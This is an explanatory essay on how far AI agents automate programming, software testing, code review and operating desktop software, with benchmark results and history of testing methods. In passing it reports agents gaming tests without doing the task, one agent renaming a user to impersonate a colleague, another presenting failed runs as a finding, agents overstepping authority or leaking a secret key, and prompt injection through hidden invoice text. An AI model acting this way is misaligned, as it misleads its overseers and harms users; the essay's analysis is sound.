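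Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that agents managed at OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's scale would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the estimated lengths were 33 times the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability rather than from METR's own tests of those models, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But the OpenAI figures alone show a large gap between how agents perform on work with a clear score and how they perform on everyday research.

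Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave tasks from its own staff to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

An agent that completes 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of the work, because someone has to check which tasks it completed correctly. Suppose a researcher hands over 100 three-hour tasks and spends 20 minutes checking each result. The successes save 138 hours and the checking takes 33, so if the failures are useless, the net saving is 105 of 300 hours, or 35%. Agents also cost money when they fail. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The company still considers people "central to AI development"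 (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

### A browser and a compiler

Some developers have tried to get past the limits of a single agent by running many at once. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said its agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. In an earlier arrangement, all the agents had equal status and claimed their own tasks. Twenty of them got about as much done as two or three, because they waited for one another, and they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out. The number of lines is a poor measure of the browser's quality, and some programmers who downloaded the code couldn't compile it at first.

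Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, chose a project that was easier to check. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working without internet access, wrote a compiler for C, an older language used for much of the world's basic software. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could translate Linux, a widely used operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections Carlini tried.

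Backus's group spent 18 person-years on the FORTRAN translator, but the group had to invent many of the methods it used. Claude had learned from decades of published work on compilers, and existing tests defined what its compiler should do.

Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests, the feedback the agents received and the way they shared the work. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

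His solution used GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had translated. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried to fix several of these limitations, with little success. By then, new features and bug fixes often broke parts of the compiler that had worked.

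## How far software testing has been automated

Carlini's agents wrote a compiler largely on their own, but they depended on tests that other people had written and on GCC to show which results were wrong. People can leave programming to machines only as far as something reliable checks the result. Testing consists of four jobs, and machines took them over in different decades and to different degrees:

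| Job | In the shop | How far machines do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Computing the discount for all eight orders | Almost entirely, routinely since about 2000 |
| Choosing inputs | Thinking of an order for exactly $1,000 | Largely, with methods from the 1970s and 1980s that spread in the 2010s |
| Judging outputs | Knowing that this order earns no discount | Crashes since the 1980s, other faults only in part |
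| Deciding what matters | Fixing this before a crooked button | People still do most of it |

Running tests was the easiest part of testing to automate. Free tools such as JUnit, which Kent Beck and Erich Gamma wrote for the Java language in 1997, made automated test runs routine, though a person usually still had to write the tests.

### Random characters and crashing programs

One simple way to choose test inputs automatically is to generate them at random. This method grew out of an accident in the late 1980s, when a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a dial-up connection. Rain caused noise on the telephone line, which added random characters to his commands. To his surprise, they crashed several standard programs.

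In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then did the same thing on purpose. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters, and fed these to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. On each version they tested fully, about 25% to 33% of the programs crashed or hung (seemed to run forever). One fault came from the same programming habit that had let the Internet worm of 1988 into other people's computers.

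Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung. They could therefore automate the judging of outputs too, because no program should crash or hang, whatever its purpose. But a program that gave a wrong answer still passed. If the shop fed its discount program a million random order totals, the program would finish normally every time, even when it wrongly gave a $50 discount on an order of exactly $1,000.

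Random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with the letters SALE. Each character has 256 possible values, so random input would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program run for each input, and keeps any input that reaches a new part so that it can make further changes to it. If the program checks the letters one at a time, an input beginning with S reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it until it produces one beginning with SA. If each attempt picks one of the four characters at random and replaces it with a random value, the fuzzer needs about 1,000 attempts per letter, or 4,000 in all.

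Google has offered this kind of testing free to open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,311 projects in September 2025. It also cites an earlier analysis of about 23,000 bugs found by the service, which showed that recent code changes had introduced 77% of them. That is a good reason to repeat the tests daily instead of running them once before a release.

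Developers still have to write fuzz targets, short programs that pass the random input to the part they want to test. Fuzzers also find some faults much more easily than others. Shirai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 13 fuzzers searched for more than 100 vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers were best at finding misuse of memory and other resources, and worse at finding mistakes in numerical calculations, which seldom cause crashes.

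### One input for each path

Some faults occur for so few inputs that random testing will almost certainly miss them. This three-line program, adapted from an example in Cadar's 2009 talk *KLEE*, should return the absolute value of a number, which is the number without its minus sign:

```
if x < 0 then return -x
if x == 1234 then return -x
return x
```

When `x` is 1234, the function returns −1234. If `x` can be any of the roughly 4.3 billion whole numbers that fit in 32 bits, a randomly chosen value has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being 1234.

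Symbolic execution finds it at once. The idea dates from the 1970s, when James King of IBM described it in *A New Approach to Program Testing*. Instead of running the program on a particular number, the tool runs it on a symbol that stands for any number, and keeps track of what must be true of `x` at each point:

1. At the first line, `x` could be negative or not, so the tool follows both possibilities. If `x` < 0, the program returns −`x` and this path ends.
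2. If `x` ≥ 0, the program reaches the second line, where the path splits again. One branch requires `x` = 1234 and returns −`x`.
3. The other branch requires `x` ≥ 0 and `x` ≠ 1234, and returns `x`.
4. A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, picks an input for each path, for example −1, 1234 and 0.

Three tests now cover every path through the program. Cadar's tool, KLEE, generated tests that covered an average of over 90% of the code in about 160 programs. But a program with 30 independent "if" statements in a row has more than a billion paths, so such tools can follow only some of the paths through a large program.

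In this example the tool picks the right input, but the program returns −1234 instead of crashing. The test reveals the fault only if somebody has stated that an absolute value is never negative.

### Knowing the right answer

Barr, Harman and colleagues argued in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015) that automated testing had a bottleneck in the test oracle problem, the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs, with many successes, but that work did not help anyone check the outputs. For most software in industry, a person still had to check them.

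In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that for some programs, even a person can't tell whether the output is correct. People write many programs, such as those that forecast next month's sales, because they don't know the answer. Other programs produce too much output for anyone to check.

Barr and colleagues call a crash an implicit oracle, because crashing is wrong in nearly every program. Testers can also use an existing program as an oracle, such as the previous version of the one being tested or a rival to it, as Carlini did with GCC. That works only if the other program is correct and is supposed to do the same thing.

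Another partial solution, metamorphic testing, checks how outputs relate to each other. The tester may not know the correct discount for an order of $7,316.40, but under the shop's rule an order twice as large should earn exactly twice the discount. A machine can check this for millions of orders without being given the correct discount for any of them. The check would catch a program that rounds badly or loses a digit in large numbers, but it would miss one that always gave 6% instead of 5%.

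### Changing the program to test the tests

A set of tests can run every line of a program and still miss an obvious mistake. Suppose the shop also gives a discount on orders of 100 items or more, but the programmer has written `items > 100`. Tests with orders of 50 and 150 items both pass, even though an order of exactly 100 items wrongly gets no discount.

Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, looks for gaps like this. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has detected the change. If they all pass, the tests can't tell the mutant from the original. Here one mutant has `>=` in place of `>`:

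| Items ordered | Program as written (`>`) | Mutant (`>=`) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No discount | No discount |
| 100 | No discount | Discount |
| 150 | Discount | Discount |

The mutant survives, so the tester learns that no test covers exactly 100 items. She adds that case and has to write down the expected result. If she looks up the shop's rule, she writes "discount", the test fails, and she has found the bug. But the test passes if she copies the program's output and writes "no discount". It then helps keep the bug in place, because it will fail when anyone corrects the program.

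The method also takes a lot of computing time. If the tests take two minutes, running them on 1,000 mutants one after another takes 33 hours. Some mutants also survive because the change doesn't affect the program's output. In the program that returns the larger of two numbers, replacing `a >= b` with `a > b` matters only when the numbers are equal, and then the result is the same whichever one is returned. No test can detect that mutant, and a person may spend some time finding out why.

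### Tests written by language models

Language models can propose the expected result as well as the input, because they can read the rule in English. It is harder to establish whether their tests are good. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes TestGen-LLM, which Meta used to improve its existing tests. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the tool's test cases compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had reached. Engineers across Meta later accepted 73% of its recommendations at events where they worked on tests.

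That 73% applies only to tests that had survived automatic filtering, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of what the model wrote was useful. A filter that keeps only tests that pass on the current code also throws away any test that fails because the code is wrong. The remaining tests can still detect when a later change breaks something that works today.

More tests don't necessarily lead to better programs. Bhati describes a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues (not the group that built Codex) of the tests agents wrote while working on SWE-bench problems. The agents wrote tests about as often on the problems they failed as on those they solved. Many of the tests printed values for the agent to read instead of checking them against an expected result. Asking the agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to how many problems they solved.

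Almost four decades after he began fuzzing Unix programs, Barton Miller returned to them in a study of code written by AI. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compared ten standard Linux programs with versions that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the manuals, without access to the originals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for every item, but they weren't allowed to fuzz their own code. The researchers then fuzzed both versions of each program and found 19 distinct faults in the versions written by people and 5 in the agents' versions. Three of those five came from libraries that both versions used.

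This is good evidence that agents can write programs that seldom crash, although the originals may have been in the model's training data. It is weaker evidence that the programs do what they should. In one case, the agents' version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, did better than the original in fuzzing because it avoided a crash. It avoided the crash because it never adopts the user's language settings, but for the same reason it silently drops accented and other non-English characters that the user types, which the original accepts.

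The agents' own tests missed much larger faults. In the agents' version of less, a program for reading text on the screen, eleven of the options described in the manual had no effect. The program accepted and stored each option but never used it. Yet 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some of them checked only that the program accepted an option.

The agents' version of make, a tool that builds other software, passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying it on the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, including several databases. Fixing the problems took about another week. The agents had derived the tests and the program from the same manual, so a feature they misunderstood or overlooked could be missing from both. Linux and the databases came from elsewhere, so they could reveal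 such gaps.

Agents rewarded for passing tests also sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task. Bhati reports that researchers saw this in 13.8% of attempts on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks. People whose pay depends on a target do something similar, but an agent may try thousands of approaches, and any gap between the tests and the real aim makes it more likely that one of them will pass without doing the task. Developers can guard against this by hiding some tests from the agent or having someone use the finished program for real work.

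### Finding security flaws

AI's clearest results in testing are in security, partly because many flaws are easy to demonstrate once found. In August 2023 Google began using language models to write fuzz targets. The Hacker News (2024) reported that by November 2024 these had covered over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. One of them exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the internet. The flaw let a program write outside its own area of memory and had probably existed for two decades. Google said that the existing human-written fuzz targets could not have found it.

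In that case a model helped to choose the inputs, and the fuzzer still watched for crashes. Models can now also recognise flaws that don't crash anything. The security company Trail of Bits tracks its AI-assisted search of 70 open-source projects on a page called *Issues found*. In August 2026, the page listed 2,036 potential bugs. It marked 1,357 as reported and confirmed, and the projects had merged fixes for 466. Several of the bugs were in go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted messages, which accepted some signatures and keys that were weaker than the rules require. The library runs normally on such a message, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect the flaw. Finding it requires knowing the rules, which the model can get from published standards.

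A model can detect that a signature is too weak without help from anyone at the project. But the shop's discount rule isn't in any published standard, so only the owner knows whether $1,000 is supposed to qualify.

Somebody also has to decide which faults are worth fixing. Shafique and colleagues found that both versions of grep, a program that searches text, could hang on a search pattern with many plus signs in a row. Each extra plus sign can double the memory the search needs, and 27 of them can require more than 100 gigabytes. The underlying library's maintainers have known about this for years and class such faults as bugs but not as security vulnerabilities. Grep's manual warns users about them. That may be reasonable when people search their own files, but on a website that accepts patterns from strangers, such a fault could let one of them bring down the server.

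### Proofs that cover every input

Automated testing leaves most inputs untried, however many tests a machine runs. Formal verification can cover all of them with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. In 1989, Miller and colleagues mentioned it as the proper way to establish that a program is correct, and offered random testing as a less laborious complement because proofs weren't yet easy to apply to large systems. Proofs continued to take a lot of work, and the one for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

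In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found in them. The proofs cover certain security properties, not everything the libraries are supposed to do, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library's results are correct.

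The seL4 proof establishes more, because it shows that the code does what a detailed specification describes. The 123 libraries and the 20 person-years therefore don't measure the same kind of work. But a main reason so few programs had proofs was the labour of writing them, and a model can now do much of that work. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap.

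People do have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. This is fairly easy for memory errors, for the same reason that fuzzing is. Hardly any program should read or write memory that doesn't belong to it, so the same statement suits thousands of libraries. The shop's discount rule would need its own specification, and, as Brooks objected in 1986, a proof can't show that the specification is right.

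### Whether agents can replace human code review

Most software changes come without a proof of correctness, so teams have a colleague read each one before it joins the shared code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should now do this for all but the riskiest changes. He cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements, and seldom caught deep logic errors. Changes also often wait more than a day for a reviewer. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests within minutes, then fix the problems it finds and run the tests again.

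Monperrus considers human review of agent-written code a dead end, because the code usually looks right, the tests pass, and a tired reviewer approves it without much thought. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

His point about tired reviewers is a plausible criticism of human review, but it doesn't show that agents do better. He presents no new measurements, and his main evidence of what agents can do is their score on SWE-bench. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed that benchmark's tests.

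Shafique and colleagues tried using agents to review programs that another agent had written. One reviewer started afresh, compared the program with the manual and sent it back if anything was wrong. Another looked for security flaws. The reviewers found many problems. In the text viewer less, one found inputs that exposed over 200 cases where the program used memory it had never filled. In the file-transfer program tnftp, another noticed that a malicious server could send hidden commands to the user's screen.

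The reviewing agents also missed a great deal. The version of make that could hardly build anything had passed more than 20 rounds of their review. In grep, a reviewer reported a fault that didn't exist, an agent changed the code to fix it, and the next reviewer consulted the manual and had the change undone. The researchers concluded that approval by such a reviewer isn't strong evidence that a program is complete.

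Automated review is less useful if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a change has 100 faults and a reviewer finds 80 of them. A second reviewer who is equally good, but whose oversights are unrelated to the first one's, finds 16 of the remaining 20. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly the same faults as the first, it finds none of them, and adding more such reviewers doesn't help. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to produce, and suggests using several different models. He also accepts that a malicious contributor could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. Human reviewers overlook faults too, but they are less likely to overlook the same ones as a model.

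Programmers disagree about how well automated code review works. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed articles and online discussions about review. Some writers reported that automated reviewers catch most planted bugs. Others complained that the tools comment on style, miss faults that appear only under heavy use, and flag safe code. These are opinions, and some come from companies that sell the tools. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes developers' lack of trust as the main obstacle to using fully automated AI engineers.

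Developers' behaviour is better evidence than their writing, though it's also hard to interpret. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public projects, more than half of the agent-written changes that developers merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. But in 40% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 22% for human changes. Independent review is therefore rarer for agents' changes than for people's if that developer counts as the author, but more common if the developer counts as a reviewer.

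Programmers review each other's code both to find faults and to understand the program. Naur considered this understanding the main product of programming. Several of the writers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample feared that if agents both write and approve the code, nobody on the team will understand it well enough to repair it or to review the next change. Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change on request, often better than a busy colleague would, although he concedes that teams would need other ways to pass on unwritten knowledge. If agents also did all the repairs, the team might need less of this understanding, but someone would still have to notice when the agents were wrong.

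For now, a common proposal is to sort changes by risk, let automatic checks approve the routine ones and send the others to a person. Reviewers can then concentrate on changes where a mistake would be serious, provided that the sorting is right. Changing `>=` to `>` in a discount rule looks routine because it removes only one character, but it affects what customers pay.

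## Machines that operate software made for people

A clerk still has to type orders into the shop's discount program, no matter how well a firm writes and tests it. People automated parts of this work long before machines could read a screen.

### Macros, demonstrations and software robots

A macro is a stored series of keystrokes or commands that a program replays on request. Users of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 wrote them in the 1980s, and scripts did the same for commands typed to an operating system. Suppose the clerk has a list of phone orders and records a macro that copies the next total, presses Tab three times in the order form, pastes the total and presses Enter. The macro works until a new version of the till program adds a box for the customer's email address. The third Tab then lands one box too early, and the macro pastes the total into the wrong box because it doesn't check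 what is on the screen.

In programming by demonstration, the computer generalises from the user's actions. Allen Cypher's Eager, which he built at Apple around 1990, monitored people's actions in HyperCard, a program for making linked on-screen cards. When Eager detected a repeated pattern, it highlighted the item it predicted the user would click next. If the predictions were right, the user could tell it to finish the job. But a few examples fit many patterns, as with FlashFill's phone numbers. Someone who copies three orders in a row may want all of them copied, or only those above $1,000. Eager also needed HyperCard to report what each click meant, and most programs of the time did not provide this information.

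In the 2000s, companies such as Blue Prism and UiPath began selling what became known as robotic process automation (RPA). A software robot logs in to a program as an employee would, reads a value from one screen and types it into another, following a flowchart that staff have drawn up. It finds a button by its internal name, its position or its appearance. RPA suited companies whose old systems had no other way to exchange data. In 2015, the phone company Telefónica O2 had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, according to a case study by Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig.

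The flowchart covers only what its designer foresaw. If a supplier renames a button, the robot can't find it. If a warning appears that the password expires in three days, the robot may stop, or click on whatever is now in the expected place. A robot that uses five programs might need ten repairs a year if each program changes its screens twice a year. Those repairs are worth making for thousands of identical transactions a month, but not for a job that comes up twice a week, and much office work consists of such jobs.

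### One step of a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent works out each action from what is on the screen at the time. To enter an order for $1,000, it might go through these steps:

1. The harness, the program around the model, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of earlier actions.
2. The model finds the box labelled "Order total" and produces a short command, such as `click(412, 305)`. The numbers are the position in pixels.
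3. The harness moves the mouse there, clicks, waits a moment and takes another screenshot.
4. The model sees the cursor in the box and produces `type("1000")`.

If the password warning appears, the model can read it, close it and carry on, although nobody planned for it. The model can also use a button that has moved, as long as it recognises the button.

The harness can also send the model the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen buttons, boxes and labels that programs provide for blind users' screen readers. The model can then choose the text box named "Order total" without estimating its position. This avoids a mistake that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates with AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right control and still fail because its tap landed slightly off. But programmers often leave labels out, and a drawing or a map may have no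 useful list.

The agent can also avoid the screen. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands meant for other programs. The agent could then enter the order with one call, such as `create_order(customer=318, total=1000)`, and get back an order number or an error message. Xu (2026) explains in *AI Agent Systems* that software can check such a call before executing it and reject a total that isn't a number.

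A direct call is usually cheaper and more reliable than using the screen, since it replaces a dozen screenshots and can't click in the wrong place. But it requires somebody to have built a programming interface, which may cover only part of what the screen offers. An agent that uses the screen can in principle operate any software a person can.

Most agents now use both the screen and more direct methods such as code, APIs and files. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a study of long computer tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on the direct methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on them and 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well where the data had a clear structure, but worse when a restriction appeared only on the screen, for example in a note beside a form.

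### From toy web pages to a whole desktop

The first tests of such agents used artificial web pages. MiniWoB, which researchers at Stanford and OpenAI published in 2017, consisted of about 100 tiny pages with tasks such as clicking a named button or choosing a date. The first agents completed a range of the simpler tasks but performed far worse than people. In 2022 a DeepMind system matched average human performance on an extended version of the test after training on 2.4 million human demonstrations.

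WebArena (2023) came closer to real use by setting 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a site for sharing code and other websites. People completed 78% and the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14%. OpenAI's first computer-use agent reached 58% in January 2025.

OSWorld, from April 2024, tests how well AI agents use a whole desktop. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a saved copy of a computer with certain files and programs open. The agent follows an instruction in English, and a script then checks the resulting files and settings, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes. At first the best model completed 12% of the tasks, while people completed 72%. XLANG Lab, the research group that created the test, released a revised version in July 2025, as *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had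 completed 86.0% of the tasks in this version, and the best agent system had completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

These scores show that models can find and operate the controls of ordinary programs, which they could hardly do two years earlier. They don't show that agents are better than an experienced clerk. The 72.4%, which gentic.news calls a "human-expert baseline", came from computer science students who hadn't used the programs or seen the tasks before. The typical task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two programs.

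High scores don't always carry over to other software. On *OpenComputer* (2026), a test with a wider range of programs, one small model completed 5.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.3% on OSWorld. Another fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. Larger models did much better, and the best, GPT-5.4, completed 68.3%.

### An expense claim with a surprise in the middle

XLANG Lab and its collaborators responded with a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses on an old-fashioned company website. It must read the company's guide, find the amounts on untidy receipts, match them with emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Two of the records conflict, and the agent should ask the user about this before submitting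 the form.

In June 2026 the best model completed 20.6% of these tasks. With partial credit, based on an average of 27 checks per task, it scored 54.8%. The agents forgot restrictions, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check their work. They seldom had trouble with buttons or code.

Scores rose quickly after that, although the versions of the test differ. Steel.dev, a site that collects such results, lists the second and third of these:

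| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on modified tasks | 77.9% | 41.7% |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a partial score of 89.3% on a subset of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Part of the increase comes from the change of version, since Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the same subset. A partial score is also a poor measure of how many tasks the agent finished, and an accounts department may still reject an expense claim with nine tenths of the details right.

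*cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that earlier research found agents slower than people. That has probably changed for long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 72.6%, compared with 75 minutes and 65.7% for its predecessor.

Cost has fallen too. Opus 4.8 used about $72 worth of computing per task and completed about one in five, so each completed task cost roughly $350. Simular Sai used $15.70 worth per task, or about $56 per completed task. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $48 for 1.6 hours. None of these figures includes the time someone spends checking which tasks the agent completed.

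### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do for coding agents. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without a mistake. But it gets a new screenshot after every action, so it can detect that the wrong menu has opened and close it. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, its chance of completing the task rises to about 82%.

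Mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks, so they aren't independent. If Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9% chance of passing each of 27 checks, it would have fully completed about one task in a thousand. It fully completed 41.7% of tasks, so it must have done some perfectly and others badly.

Even so, the models of early 2026 had a limited ability to recover from mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.8% of the tasks on the revised OSWorld, taking about 30 steps per task. That is the success rate expected if 99.37% of steps leave no lasting mistake. At the same rate per step, it would complete about 13% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where it averaged 318 steps, and it actually completed 13.9%. The close match is partly luck, because the new tasks are harder in other ways and the model completed 18.2% when it could send several actions at once. But an agent that was good at finding its earlier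 mistakes should have done better than this calculation predicts. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the models it examined spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

### Commissioned projects and office jobs

TheAgentCompany, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published in December 2024, put AI agents to work in a simulated software firm. The agents had 175 tasks in programming, finance, administration and other areas, and could message colleagues played by language models. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks at first and 30% in a 2025 update, with models that are now well out of date. One agent couldn't find the person it needed on the firm's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

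The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance work. Its 240 self-contained projects come from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, video, data analysis and software, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Together, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

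When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in summer 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

For the summer results, the agents worked on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs and could use both the screen and direct commands. Each project was limited to 24 hours and $50 ($150 for Fable 5). A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it, which improved the results.

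The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which is itself a computer-use task.

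Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizons depend on success falling as tasks get longer, which is true of coding but not of this mixture of work. An agent may finish a large piece of digital art in minutes but be unable to write down a short tune it hears. The number of steps therefore matters less here than whether the agent has the necessary skill at all.

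A freelancer's work only has to satisfy the client, but an employee also has to know how her organisation likes things done. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of their research organisation's regular work and judged the results by the standard they apply to staff. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the house style. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

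The test no longer included making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. That is better evidence of useful automation than a benchmark score, though it concerns one small task in an organisation that studies AI. Companies publish many scores for computer-use agents but much less about how often the agents can be relied on. OpenAI suggests using Astra to fill in online forms, update customer records and tidy calendars. A shop using it for these tasks would still have to decide how much it may do without asking.

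### Permissions, payments and hostile instructions

An agent that uses the clerk's login can do whatever she can do, including issue refunds and delete customer records. With an API, the shop can often grant narrower access, such as permission to create orders but not to refund them. Many programs don't let the shop set such limits for users who work through the screen.

Agents can also cause harm through actions that the user did allow. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploading a project to a code-sharing website published a secret access key left in one of the files. In another, it saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI tested whether its models overstep their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6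 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company based this test on a known incident, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of failure.

Long tasks are feasible when an agent can recover from its errors, but it can't undo a payment or an email it has already sent. Xu recommends letting agents read freely, but requiring extra checks or human confirmation before they do anything irreversible. This works if such actions are rare. A shop clerk who must approve 200 orders a day saves some typing, but she still has to check each order as carefully as before, and she may stop looking after the first fifty. The shop could ask her to approve only unusual orders, if the agent can recognise them.

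Web pages and emails can also contain instructions planted by strangers, an attack known as prompt injection. A supplier's invoice might include a request, in white text on a white background, to send the customer list to a certain address. A person wouldn't see it, and would be unlikely to obey it if she did. The model receives both the invoice and the shop owner's instructions as text, and training makes it more likely to follow the owner's instructions but doesn't guarantee it. More capable models aren't necessarily less vulnerable. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, about as vulnerable to malicious attacks on agents as the older Opus 4.8. A traditional software robot isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, because it copies the invoice number and ignores everything else.

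Someone also has to be responsible for an agent's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. A business that may have to pay for an agent's errors has good reason to keep a person in charge of tasks where errors are expensive, even if the agent makes fewer errors than its staff.

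### Whether software will still need screens

If agents enter the orders, the order form may go unused. Agents already avoid screens when they can, and only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a large collection of professional work, list graphical software as the main tool, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. A software firm that expects its customers to use agents might concentrate on building a good API and stop improving the form, or never build a form at all.

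People and agents will have to operate old programs without an API through their screens for as long as those programs run. Some companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. A shop that earns money from advertisements on its pages gains little from a visitor that doesn't look at the ads. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

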